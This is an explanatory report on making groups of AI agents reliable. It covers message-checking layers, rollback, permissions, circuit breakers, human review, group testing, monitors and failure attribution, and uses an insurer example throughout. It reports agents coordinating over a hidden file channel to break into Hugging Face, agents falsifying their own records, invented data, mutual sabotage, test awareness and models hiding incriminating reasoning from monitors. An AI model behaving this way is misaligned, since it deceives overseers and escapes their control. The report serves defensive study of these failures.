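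Some connections between agents, such as the package service through which OpenAI's agents coordinated, don't appear in any diagram. Isolating a shared service means giving each agent its own login and storage, and letting agents read common files but not change them. This closes a hidden channel and keeps one agent from putting made-up information in files that the others rely on. It does nothing about errors in the messages that agents are supposed to send.

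### Checking messages before agents rely on them

A simple way to improve those messages is to replace free text with a form. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Empty fields on a form would have made the agent ask for the missing details. But a form doesn't verify that its entries are true, so it would accept "excess: $0" even if the figure were wrong.

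Xie and colleagues designed a layer of software that checks the content. It sits between the agents and leaves their connections unchanged.

1. The layer intercepts each message and splits it into claims that it can check separately. "The repair cost $4,200 and storm claims have no excess" becomes two claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also stores where each claim came from and which others support or contradict it.
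3. It labels a claim green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
4. The operator's chosen setting decides what happens to yellow claims. "Speed" passes them on with a warning. "Balanced" checks those from influential agents, such as ones that summarise or decide, against outside evidence. "Strict" checks them all. A claim that passes turns green and one that fails turns red. An undecided claim goes on with a warning but stays out of the confirmed record.
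5. If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds back the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
6. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the layer drops the red claims and marks any that are still yellow as high risk. This prevents an endless exchange.

The researchers tested the layer in three frameworks by planting false claims, some stated plainly and others disguised as official or urgent. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own work, and with two existing safeguards. One, AGrail, accepts or rejects whole messages. The other, a control-flow guard, checks whether each handover follows a permitted route.

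| Method | Final product free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable product | Seconds per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

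AGrail and the control-flow guard kept most products clean largely by preventing the agents from finishing. The layer, by contrast, can reject one sentence and keep the rest, so useful information still gets through. The Balanced setting looks like the best trade-off, because Strict uses nearly twice as many tokens for one or two more good results in a hundred.

Some results were worse than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the Speed setting kept out official-looking claims in only 58.3% of runs. All three settings kept out urgent-looking claims in 76.7% of LangGraph runs, so the extra checking did not improve protection against them.

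Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues removed the layer's power to hold back messages, only 3% of products were free of the false claim, about the same as the 2% with no defence. The weakened layer still used about 35,000 tokens a run, compared with 7,400 with no defence. A company that only logs warnings may therefore use most of the tokens a full safeguard would need and get almost none of the benefit.

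The layer also does more to slow the spread of an error than to correct it. In LangGraph, the Speed setting cut the estimated chance of transmission from 0.42 to 0.07, and the final share of agents that had adopted the claim fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimated recovery rate was zero, so the error remained above the growth threshold. The number of adopters would still grow by about 12% a round at first, doubling roughly every six rounds. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a team working for weeks also needs some way to find and remove errors it has already accepted.

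The layer depends on an accurate and complete confirmed record. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the outside checks, and a company's records may be less complete. If the insurer's record wrongly included last year's waiver, the layer would label the false claim green and send back the message of any agent that tried to correct it. New information causes a milder form of the same problem. When one agent learns something that nobody else knows, the layer labels its claim yellow at best, and a warning may lead the others to ignore it.

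### Redundancy and different models

A company can also have several agents do the same work and use the majority answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each agent is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for causes of error that the agents share. The researchers work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents.

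In the insurer example, five assessment agents that read the shared notes would all agree on the wrong payment. They would probably do so even if each ran on a different model, because the notice is genuine but out of date. A second agent would help much more if it worked from the policy itself and never saw the notes. Reid and colleagues also suggest hiding agents' first answers from one another, varying who speaks first and assigning one agent to argue against the majority. These steps reduce conformity, but they can't supply a fact that none of the agents has.

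Mixing different models does not guarantee that one agent's error will stay contained, as an incident in the AI Village shows. In this public experiment, agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have helped more than another model.

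### Undoing what agents have done

Correcting a false claim doesn't reverse the actions that agents took because of it. Databases have long handled this problem by pairing each action with a compensating action that undoes its effect. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Suppose agents book a flight to Berlin, then a hotel there, then a train to Cologne, but can't book a hotel in Cologne. The system cancels the train first, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, because later bookings depend on earlier ones. It also records those dependencies so that it can replan only the affected part of a trip.

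Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems with models from early 2025. In one example, DeepSeek R1 made the kind of error SagaLLM is meant to prevent. When a traffic alert arrived at 1 p.m., it told a driver to set off for the airport, although under the existing plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. A permanent log of completed actions would rule this out. Chang and Geng give no success rates, however, so the tests provide little evidence of how reliable the method is.

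In SagaLLM, a language model writes the plan and works out how to undo it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of that work into ordinary software, which logs every action as it happens. After a failure, the software retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs compensating actions to undo the completed steps in reverse order. In one test, agents had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and they had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. The samples are tiny, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a clean recovery.

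Compensation has limits that no software can remove:

- Some actions have no inverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend. RAC assumes that an action with no known inverse has no side effects, which is a dangerous assumption.
- Undoing an action can be costly or can fail too. An airline may charge a cancellation fee or refuse to cancel.
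- The system may not know what happened. If a payment request returns an error, the money may still have left, and a retry could pay twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the sender can't fix this alone. The bank has to recognise a repeated request.
- Other agents may have acted in the meantime. Reversing one agent's change to a shared file could destroy another agent's work.

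Delaying an action is therefore better than reversing it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets agents change local files freely but holds back outside effects, such as payments, until it has validated the whole batch. The insurer could hold each day's payments until the evening, because cancelling a payment before it is sent is much easier than asking a customer to return $500.

A rollback also needs a trigger. In the insurer's case every payment goes through, so a system that waits for an error message would never start one. *POLAR* (2026) describes an alternative called STRATUS, which saves a checkpoint before each batch of actions. An undo agent can then reverse the batch, depending on a measure of the situation's severity. An insurer would need a similar measure, such as the average payment per claim. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that run for long periods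 and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back.

### Limiting the damage

Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. The insurer's intake agent could read documents but not change the rules for payments, and the assessment agent could not send money. These limits contain a compromised or confused agent unless it can persuade another agent to act for it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking that the principal has authorised each sensitive action. Least privilege doesn't prevent mistakes within an agent's permissions, such as the payment agent overpaying a claim.

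Quotas and rate limits keep shared resources such as a job queue usable, though they don't rank jobs by importance. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, a limit of one request every ten seconds would have cut the agents' requests by a factor of 300. But an agent that can start subagents could get around a limit on each agent, so the number of agents and their total use also need caps. Reid and colleagues add that stopping an orchestrator should stop its subagents, and that each subagent should have a time limit in case the stop signal never arrives.

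Locks are meant to keep agents from interfering with each other's work. An agent takes a lock on a task or file, and the others must wait or choose something else. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, tried this with agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they held locks for too long or failed to release them. Some changed the file without taking the lock.

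A simpler arrangement seems to work better. Anthropic had coding agents claim a task by adding a small file to their shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose another. These locks prevent duplicated work, but they don't resolve conflicts between incompatible instructions. In the experiment with three agents rewriting one program, giving only one of them permission to replace the running version would have been more useful.

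A circuit breaker automatically stops or isolates part of a system when some measure passes a limit, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010. The insurer's breaker could halt all payments once 40 payments in a day have gone out without the excess deducted. Stopping one agent wouldn't be enough, because all the agents share the same mistake. Breakers work well against errors that happen fast and show up in a measure the breaker tracks, but an error that overpaid each customer by $10 might never trip one.

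### Approval at machine speed

The insurer could also require a person to approve every payment. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 400 claims a day would take about 67 hours, or nine full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have little more than a minute per claim. Reid and colleagues warn that people in this position come to trust the system too much, tire of repeated requests and approve by reflex. The approval step then catches very little, and managers may not realise it.

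They propose sending only some decisions to people, chiefly those that are unusual, high-impact or irreversible. If 10% of claims, or 40, go to review, one person can examine them all in just under seven hours. The company should also set a maximum workload for reviewers, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

Choosing cases for review by risk can miss errors like the insurer's. An extra $500 on a modest claim looks routine, so the reviewer might see none of the 2,000 overpayments. Adding a few randomly chosen claims each day would help, because every storm claim contains the error and the reviewer would have several chances to spot it. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping some decisions for people, so that reviewers don't lose their skills. Reviewers also need the power to stop agents and reverse their actions, because otherwise refusing approval has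 no effect.

### The insurer's pipeline after the changes

Suppose the insurer now uses a program to look up the excess in each policy and subtract it. Agents still read documents and assess the damage, but they send each other forms, can't edit the shared files and have separate logins. The checking agent works from the policy and the invoice. Payments wait until evening, and the circuit breaker stops them after 40 with no excess subtracted.

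Last year's notice now does little harm. The intake agent may still misread it, but the agent can't write the waiver into the common files. If the agent enters "excess: $0" on a form, the program ignores the entry, and the message-checking layer flags the conflict with the policy.

In a worse case, an employee accidentally sets the excess to zero in the policy database. The program, the layer and the checking agent all rely on that database, so they all accept the error. The breaker still works because it only counts payments. It trips at the fortieth claim, when the insurer has approved $20,000 too much but paid none of it, whereas the original pipeline lost $1 million.

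The new design, however, makes customers wait until evening for money that used to arrive within minutes. If the insurer does waive the excess after a severe storm, the breaker will trip on correct payments, and people with damaged homes will wait until someone resets it. A higher limit would cause fewer such delays but let more errors through.

### Safeguards that cause failures

Every safeguard sometimes stops work that was fine. Suppose the insurer adds eight checks and each wrongly stops 1% of valid claims. If these mistakes are independent, the checks will together stop about 7.7% of valid claims, or roughly 31 a day. Reviewing those claims at ten minutes each would take more than five hours a day.

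Safeguards can also fail in their own ways. When Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits and gave SagaLLM a scheduling problem with no solution, it replanned ten times, performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used 5 million tokens before giving up. The researchers had to modify the published software to run it, so the original might have behaved differently. Still, a cap on retries would have ended the loop early. At Cursor, an agent added for quality control caused more bottlenecks than it removed, and Lin reports that many improvements came from taking parts out.

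*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts a more serious failure, in which agents try to repair a fault and make it worse. Companies may let agents respond to system failures, and the agents will probably handle many of them well, but one day they will encounter a fault they don't understand. The people who then take over will face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and perhaps agents that are still trying to fix it. As precedents, Hochstein points to accidents such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which automatic control made a bad situation worse.

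The objection is strongest against safeguards that are themselves agents, because they can misread a situation and act on that misreading. It is weaker against a spending cap, a withheld permission or a delayed payment, which are easy to understand and fail in predictable ways. More structure among agents can also help. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* cites an experiment in which organised peer review between agents cut ethical violations by 89%. But a company should probably start with the simple limits and add a checking agent only if it catches errors that the limits miss.

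## Testing, monitoring and investigating groups of agents

The design of the insurer's new pipeline looks safer, but the insurer has to run the agents together to find out how they behave as a group. A tester can choose a single agent's inputs in advance, but in a group each agent's input is what the others have just produced, which partly depends on what that agent did earlier. Someone testing the checking agent alone would have to guess that a false notice might affect both the payment and the notes the agent checks the payment against.

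*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares agent debates that reached a wrong answer with ones that reached the right answer. The wrong answers came from how the agents communicated, deferred to authority, combined their answers and tried to recover from errors, not simply from individual mistakes repeated in parallel.

### What a group test has to vary

The experiments in earlier sections suggest six features that a tester should vary:

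- Number of agents: the share of merged code fell steeply for some models as swarms grew.
- Mix of models: copies of one model make the same choice more often than different models do.
- Topology: a false claim spread to a whole team from the centre of a star, but rarely from a worker.
- Duration: the OpenAI agents exchanged messages for about two days before they broke into Hugging Face.
- Incentives: agents with contradictory orders sabotaged one another, while agents building a game together did not.
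- A faulty member: one agent that lies or makes mistakes shows whether the others notice.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Six features with three settings each give 729 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would take 14,580 runs. Changing one feature at a time takes fewer runs, but it misses failures that need two conditions at once. For example, the failure among the three agents rewriting one program required both contradictory orders and the power to shut one another out.

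Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If a group fails in 1% of runs, 20 runs will show no failure 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). It takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failure in n runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. Several experiments on groups of agents have used 20 runs or fewer per setting, so they can show that a failure is possible but not that it is rare.

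### The Gradient Institute's method

Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide sets out a risk management method for an organisation that controls all its agents. The method has two stages, identifying what could go wrong and analysing how likely it is. The guide doesn't cover how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on the organisation and how it uses the agents.

The organisation first matches its system to a typical arrangement, such as an orchestrator with specialists or a swarm working on one problem, because different arrangements tend to fail in different ways. It then looks for six failure modes. The table applies these to the insurer. The tests in it are illustrative and do not come from the institute.

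| Failure mode | A test the insurer could run |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Put last year's notice in one claim and count the agents that rely on it |
| Communication failures | Compare what the intake agent sent with what the assessment agent acted on |
| Monoculture collapse | Give two agents the same unclear invoices separately and count shared mistakes |
| Conformity bias | Show the checking agent a wrong payment, with and without the others' approval |
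| Deficient theory of mind | Give one agent a fact that another needs and see whether it passes the fact on |
| Mixed motives | Set one agent a target for speed and another a target for accuracy |

Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline, benchmarks of the agents' abilities, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. They also recommend testing in stages, so that the possible harm increases only as confidence in the system grows. The insurer could begin with invented claims. Next, the agents could process copies of real claims while staff still decided the payments. After that, the agents could pay four claims a day, or 1% of the total, with a person checking each one.

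A small release can miss faults. In a month it would cover about 120 claims, so a fault that affects one claim in 400 would have a 74% chance of not appearing. Failures caused by crowding, such as agents flooding a job queue, might not appear until the insurer ran the system at full volume. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that testing before release has fundamental limits, and the insurer would have to keep monitoring the system afterwards.

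### Whether the tests are valid

Reid and colleagues treat validity as central to the method. A valid test measures what it is meant to measure, produces consistent results, matches what happens in real use and gives the organisation information it can act on. A careful test can fall short of this standard, as when Xie and colleagues used a meaningless codeword to stand in for a false claim. Because scientists understand language models poorly, Reid and colleagues don't expect any single test to be conclusive, and they advise building confidence from different tests whose results agree.

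The guide focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. That was reasonable for most companies in July 2025, but staged testing works less well if agents can tell a simulation from real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

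cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result. Groups could make the problem worse, because one agent that recognises a test can tell the others.

### What system cards report

Developers publish their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In late August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena, the game with competing vending machines, and some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

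A week later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a section on unintended communication between agents. In one test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach a simulated message board, where OpenAI had posted instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. OpenAI also looked for thoughts of contacting other agents in the reasoning that agents wrote during very hard hacking tasks, like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

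| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Considered contacting other agents during hacking tasks | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

This is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI had repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour. But the test involved only one agent. OpenAI wrote the messages in advance, so nobody on the board could reply, and the result doesn't show what behaviour many Astra agents would start among themselves.

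The first row is also less certain than it looks, because it covers only what agents write down. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI also says that none of these tests measures how readily agents in its programming tool Codex contact other agents working for the same user, although it noticed this behavior internally.

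Anthropic also seems to have taken up the subject. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists part of the Mythos 5.2 card under the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

### Signs that appear only in the group

After agents are released, a monitor that examines each agent's record separately can miss what they do together, because each record may look harmless on its own. Anderson says all the monitoring arrangements he knows of examine records separately. A group-level monitor instead looks for patterns across agents.

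One such pattern is the communication graph, a map of which agents influence which. The insurer expects information to flow from intake to assessment to checking to payment, so a message from the payment agent to the intake agent would be worth checking. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes software that learns what normal exchanges look like, simulates how an incoming message might spread, and intervenes before the agents act on it. It can also cut off an agent that it identifies as harmful. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes software that reconstructs the graph afterwards from the logs of a run, then uses the failures typical of a graph of that shape to help a cheaper model diagnose what went wrong.

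Another sign is sudden convergence, when many agents adopt the same claim or plan within a short time. The rush of agents into the Hugging Face attack on 11 July is an example. Useful corrections can also spread fast, so convergence alone doesn't reveal an error. A monitor that detects it should check the claim against a source outside the group.

Monitors also need to look for channels that nobody planned. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited a deployment, found hidden paths between test runs that were supposed to be independent, and confirmed that information could travel along one of them. Rare misconduct by single agents matters more when such paths exist, because other agents can copy it faster than anyone corrects it. Wu and colleagues recommend regular audits for such paths and training that makes agents better at resisting and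 recovering from bad examples.

Resource use can expose a hidden channel without anyone reading the messages. Wijk and colleagues report that when OpenAI copied the package service's cache on 20 July, the copy held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. The number of new folders per hour would probably have looked unusual long before then. But tracking that number helps only if someone investigates the cause, as the service's earlier crash had shown.

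### A detector of cascades

Venkatesh and colleagues' CASPIAN system combines several of these signs. It monitors four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and the programs that agents run. After each turn, it produces a table of influences for every pair of agents that can affect each other. Each entry is an estimate of how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's next behaviour, beyond what the other's own history predicts.

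From this table the detector calculates two numbers (its largest singular values). Roughly, λ₁ measures the strongest pattern in which influence flows through the group, and λ₂ measures the second strongest. The gap between them is:

g = 1 − λ₂ ÷ λ₁

In ordinary teamwork one pattern of influence dominates, so the gap between λ₁ and λ₂, measured as a fraction of λ₁, is large. In a cascade, influence flows along several routes that reinforce one another, and the gap shrinks. The detector enters its watch state when λ₁ and the sum of λ₁ and λ₂ both grow while the gap shrinks. For example, if λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, the sum rises from 1.2 to 1.8 and the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so all three conditions hold.

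The detector then raises the alarm at once if at least one route through the group is strong along its whole length and influence has either shifted abruptly or spread across channels. Otherwise it waits 1/g turns, rounded up (two turns in this example). It raises the alarm if the watch conditions hold for at least half of that time and influence either shifts abruptly or spreads across channels at least once.

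The published test for an abrupt shift seems to have no effect. It compares the change in λ₂ ÷ λ₁, divided by that ratio's previous value, with the undivided change. Because the previous value is below 1, the divided change is larger whenever the gap shrinks. An immediate alarm therefore depends only on the watch conditions and the strength of the route.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the detector on 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in four software frameworks. When they set it to raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless runs, it caught 79% of attacks overall and 74% of attacks within five turns of their start. The table compares it with other methods in AutoGen, the framework where it did best.

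| Method | Attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Best filter for suspicious messages | 36.1% |
| Language model reading one turn | 41.2% |
| Language model reading ten turns | 61.2% |
| Best rival that studies the communication graph | 64.5% |
| Language model reading the whole log afterwards | 71.3% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% |

The methods that monitored more of the group did better. CASPIAN itself caught only 61% of attacks overall when it had access to messages but not memory, tools or programs.

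A 5% false-alarm rate is still high for everyday use. If the insurer ran the detector on each of its 400 daily claims and one contained a cascade, it would get about 20 false alarms a day and catch the real cascade 79% of the time, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real. The detector also needs records from every channel, so it would have missed messages in a package service that nobody thought of as a channel. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test it against attackers who try to evade it.

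### Tracing a failure to its source

After an alarm or a bad result, someone has to find out where the problem began. Researchers call the automated version failure attribution, in which a program reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible.

The answer depends on what "responsible" means. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the insurer's original pipeline, correcting the intake agent's note about the excess would have prevented the overpayment, so the intake agent is responsible under the *DCFA* definition. But the checking agent could still have caught the error by reading the policy. If the payment agent pays whatever the checking agent approves, the overpayment became inevitable only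 with that approval, so the checking agent is responsible under the second definition. The insurer would want both answers, to learn where the error entered and where it could last have been stopped.

Some failures have no single source. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run may contain several steps where correcting the step would have prevented the failure. *ASCon* (2026) therefore asks for a list of the faulty agents, their faulty steps and the kind of failure at each step. Even a list fits some cases badly, such as the price spiral between the two booksellers, where changing either bot could have stopped the rise but neither bot had made a mistake.

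Attribution scores also need careful reading, because some are easier to achieve by chance than others. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates step accuracy (finding the exact step responsible for a failure) from agent accuracy (naming the agent responsible). If four agents take five steps each, a random guess finds the step 5% of the time and the agent 25% of the time.

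CASPIAN correctly identifies the agent where an attack entered in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and the benchmark. It also tries to identify the agent that relayed the attack and the one that strengthened it most. Venkatesh and colleagues report that it gets all three right in 33% to 51% of cases. But in all six settings, this figure is within 0.001 of the product of the three separate rates, so they may have multiplied the rates instead of counting cases. If so, the true figure could be higher or lower.

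Most attribution methods have a language model read the log, which is slow and, according to *DCFA*, works worse on long logs. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) instead scores each step with a small program that generates no text. On a standard benchmark, it found the faulty step more accurately than the language-model methods and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. The test sets are small, though. One, described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), has 184 failed runs, all with GPT-4o, an old model. With that many runs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

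### Six days at OpenAI

Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days takes much more work than tracing one failed run. The most detailed public example is the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether similar incidents had occurred, so the inquiry can't show how common such behaviour is.

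The investigators planned to spend two days on site but returned twice because the evidence was incomplete. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of a break-in, so they could learn little about agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the last visit, which METR (2026) dates to 15 and 16 August, OpenAI added transcripts found by a simple search for use of the board, for a total of about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially after each return visit.

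They also checked how complete their transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the action that created each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because of gaps in the transcripts, they had records of only a little over 90% of what those agents did on the board. They couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, and some of the agents had falsified parts of their records.

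People could not have read all this in time. Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed subagents. The computing was worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free.

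These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may make the attackers look better intentioned or more impressive than they were. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

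GPT-5.6 Sol had also run some of the agents in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. The findings that people checked by hand, such as quoted messages, are therefore more reliable than the counts of what agents intended, which rest largely on Sol's reading. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. Using a model from another family in this inquiry would probably have meant showing OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor's model.

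Anthropic initially missed a break-in by one of its own models because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that some were missing from the original scan, and found a fourth incident among them.

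Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is weak evidence that the search missed nothing, because a search that catches each incident 70% of the time would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic could measure the miss rate directly by hiding a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many Claude finds.

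## Governing agents that belong to different organisations

The insurer could change its agents' connections and permissions because it owned every agent. But a company whose agent buys from another company's agent can't inspect the seller's agent, read its logs or switch it off. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues set out what each party can do in the three governance tiers.

| Governance tier | New failures | Who can apply controls |
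|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Cascading errors, poor coordination | The organisation, over every agent |
| Agreed federation | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, unauthorised deals, records that stop at a company's boundary | Each member, over its own agents; the federation, through its agreement and shared systems |
| Open internet | False identities, compromised public tools, runaway copies of agents | Each organisation, over its own agents; beyond that, only voluntary cooperation |

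Each tier adds its own risks to those of the previous tier, so an agent on the open internet faces the risks of every tier. A company chooses its tier by deciding where to use its agents, regardless of how capable they are.

### One purchase in three settings

Suppose a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. The agent checks this limit once, at the start. A manager then corrects the limit to $10,000 in the company's permission system, but the agent keeps using the old figure.

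If the agent orders from the company's own warehouse, the mistake is easy to fix. The warehouse's agent might set aside $18,000 worth of servers, but the company can cancel the reservation and make the purchasing agent check its limit before every order. The company doesn't need anyone else's consent to do either.

Reid and colleagues describe the same mistake in an online marketplace. The purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days and agrees a price above the corrected limit. The company can't cancel this deal by itself, and the supplier may already have shipped the servers. In practice, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

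The company could have required a person to approve large purchases. The marketplace could have made both agents confirm the terms before the deal became binding, then allowed a cooling-off period. The members' agreement could have defined important words, because two agents can fill in the same form and mean different things. For example, "delivery on Friday" might mean that the servers leave the warehouse on Friday or that they arrive that day.

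Other failures in a federation need joint action because no member sees the whole system. If each company keeps its own logs, nobody may be able to reconstruct how a deal went wrong. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each member signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing commits the member to that account, though it doesn't prove the account is true. They also recommend joint tests, since one company can't accurately simulate another's agents.

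Now suppose the purchasing agent finds the servers for $9,000 on an unfamiliar website. Hundreds of other agents vouch for the seller, but the seller created all of them. The company pays, the servers never arrive, and the seller returns the next day under another name. The purchase was within the correct limit, so fixing the original mistake would not have prevented the loss.

Reid and colleagues give two options for a company whose agent operates on the open internet. The company can restrict the agent, for example by letting it compare prices anywhere but buy only from approved suppliers. Or it can let the agent act more freely but deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards, an arrangement called polycentric governance. Restricting the agent works today, but the company will miss some good offers. The voluntary approach depends on shared systems that are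 mostly still immature.

### Linking an agent to someone responsible

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these shared systems to the traffic lights and speed cameras that roads need in addition to driver training. The paper proposes agent infrastructure that identifies who is responsible, shapes how agents deal with one another, and detects and repairs harm.

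Identity binding means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The identity need not be public. Similarly, other drivers see only the number on a car's licence plate, but the authorities can look up the owner. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent and could link subagents to the agent that created them. An investigator could then trace a harmful job even if an agent had split it among many subagents.

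The supplier also needs to know what the purchasing agent is allowed to do. A record of delegated authority could name the company, the permitted purchase, the spending limit and an expiry time. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) mentions a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that proposes narrow, short-lived authorisations for calls between agents. If each authorisation had lasted an hour, the purchasing agent would have had to renew it many times during the negotiation and would have received the corrected limit.

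Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire early. Agents that run for weeks must then renew their credentials often, which is awkward.

### What current systems provide

Companies have already built parts of this infrastructure:

- Connections: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another.
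- Payments: Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and banks can see that an agent made them. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time.
- Identification on websites: with Web Bot Auth, an agent can identify itself when it requests a page.
- Credentials: mature standards exist for digital certificates that anyone can check, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents.

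*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that large markets for agents need reliable authentication and billing as well as a way to exchange messages. Existing login systems meet only part of this need. OAuth, which lets people use one account to sign in to many websites, can let a service identify the user an agent acts for. But Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity across services or connect subagents to their parent.

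Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that helped make secure web connections nearly universal. Nobody yet has both the standing and the funding to provide a similar service for agents.

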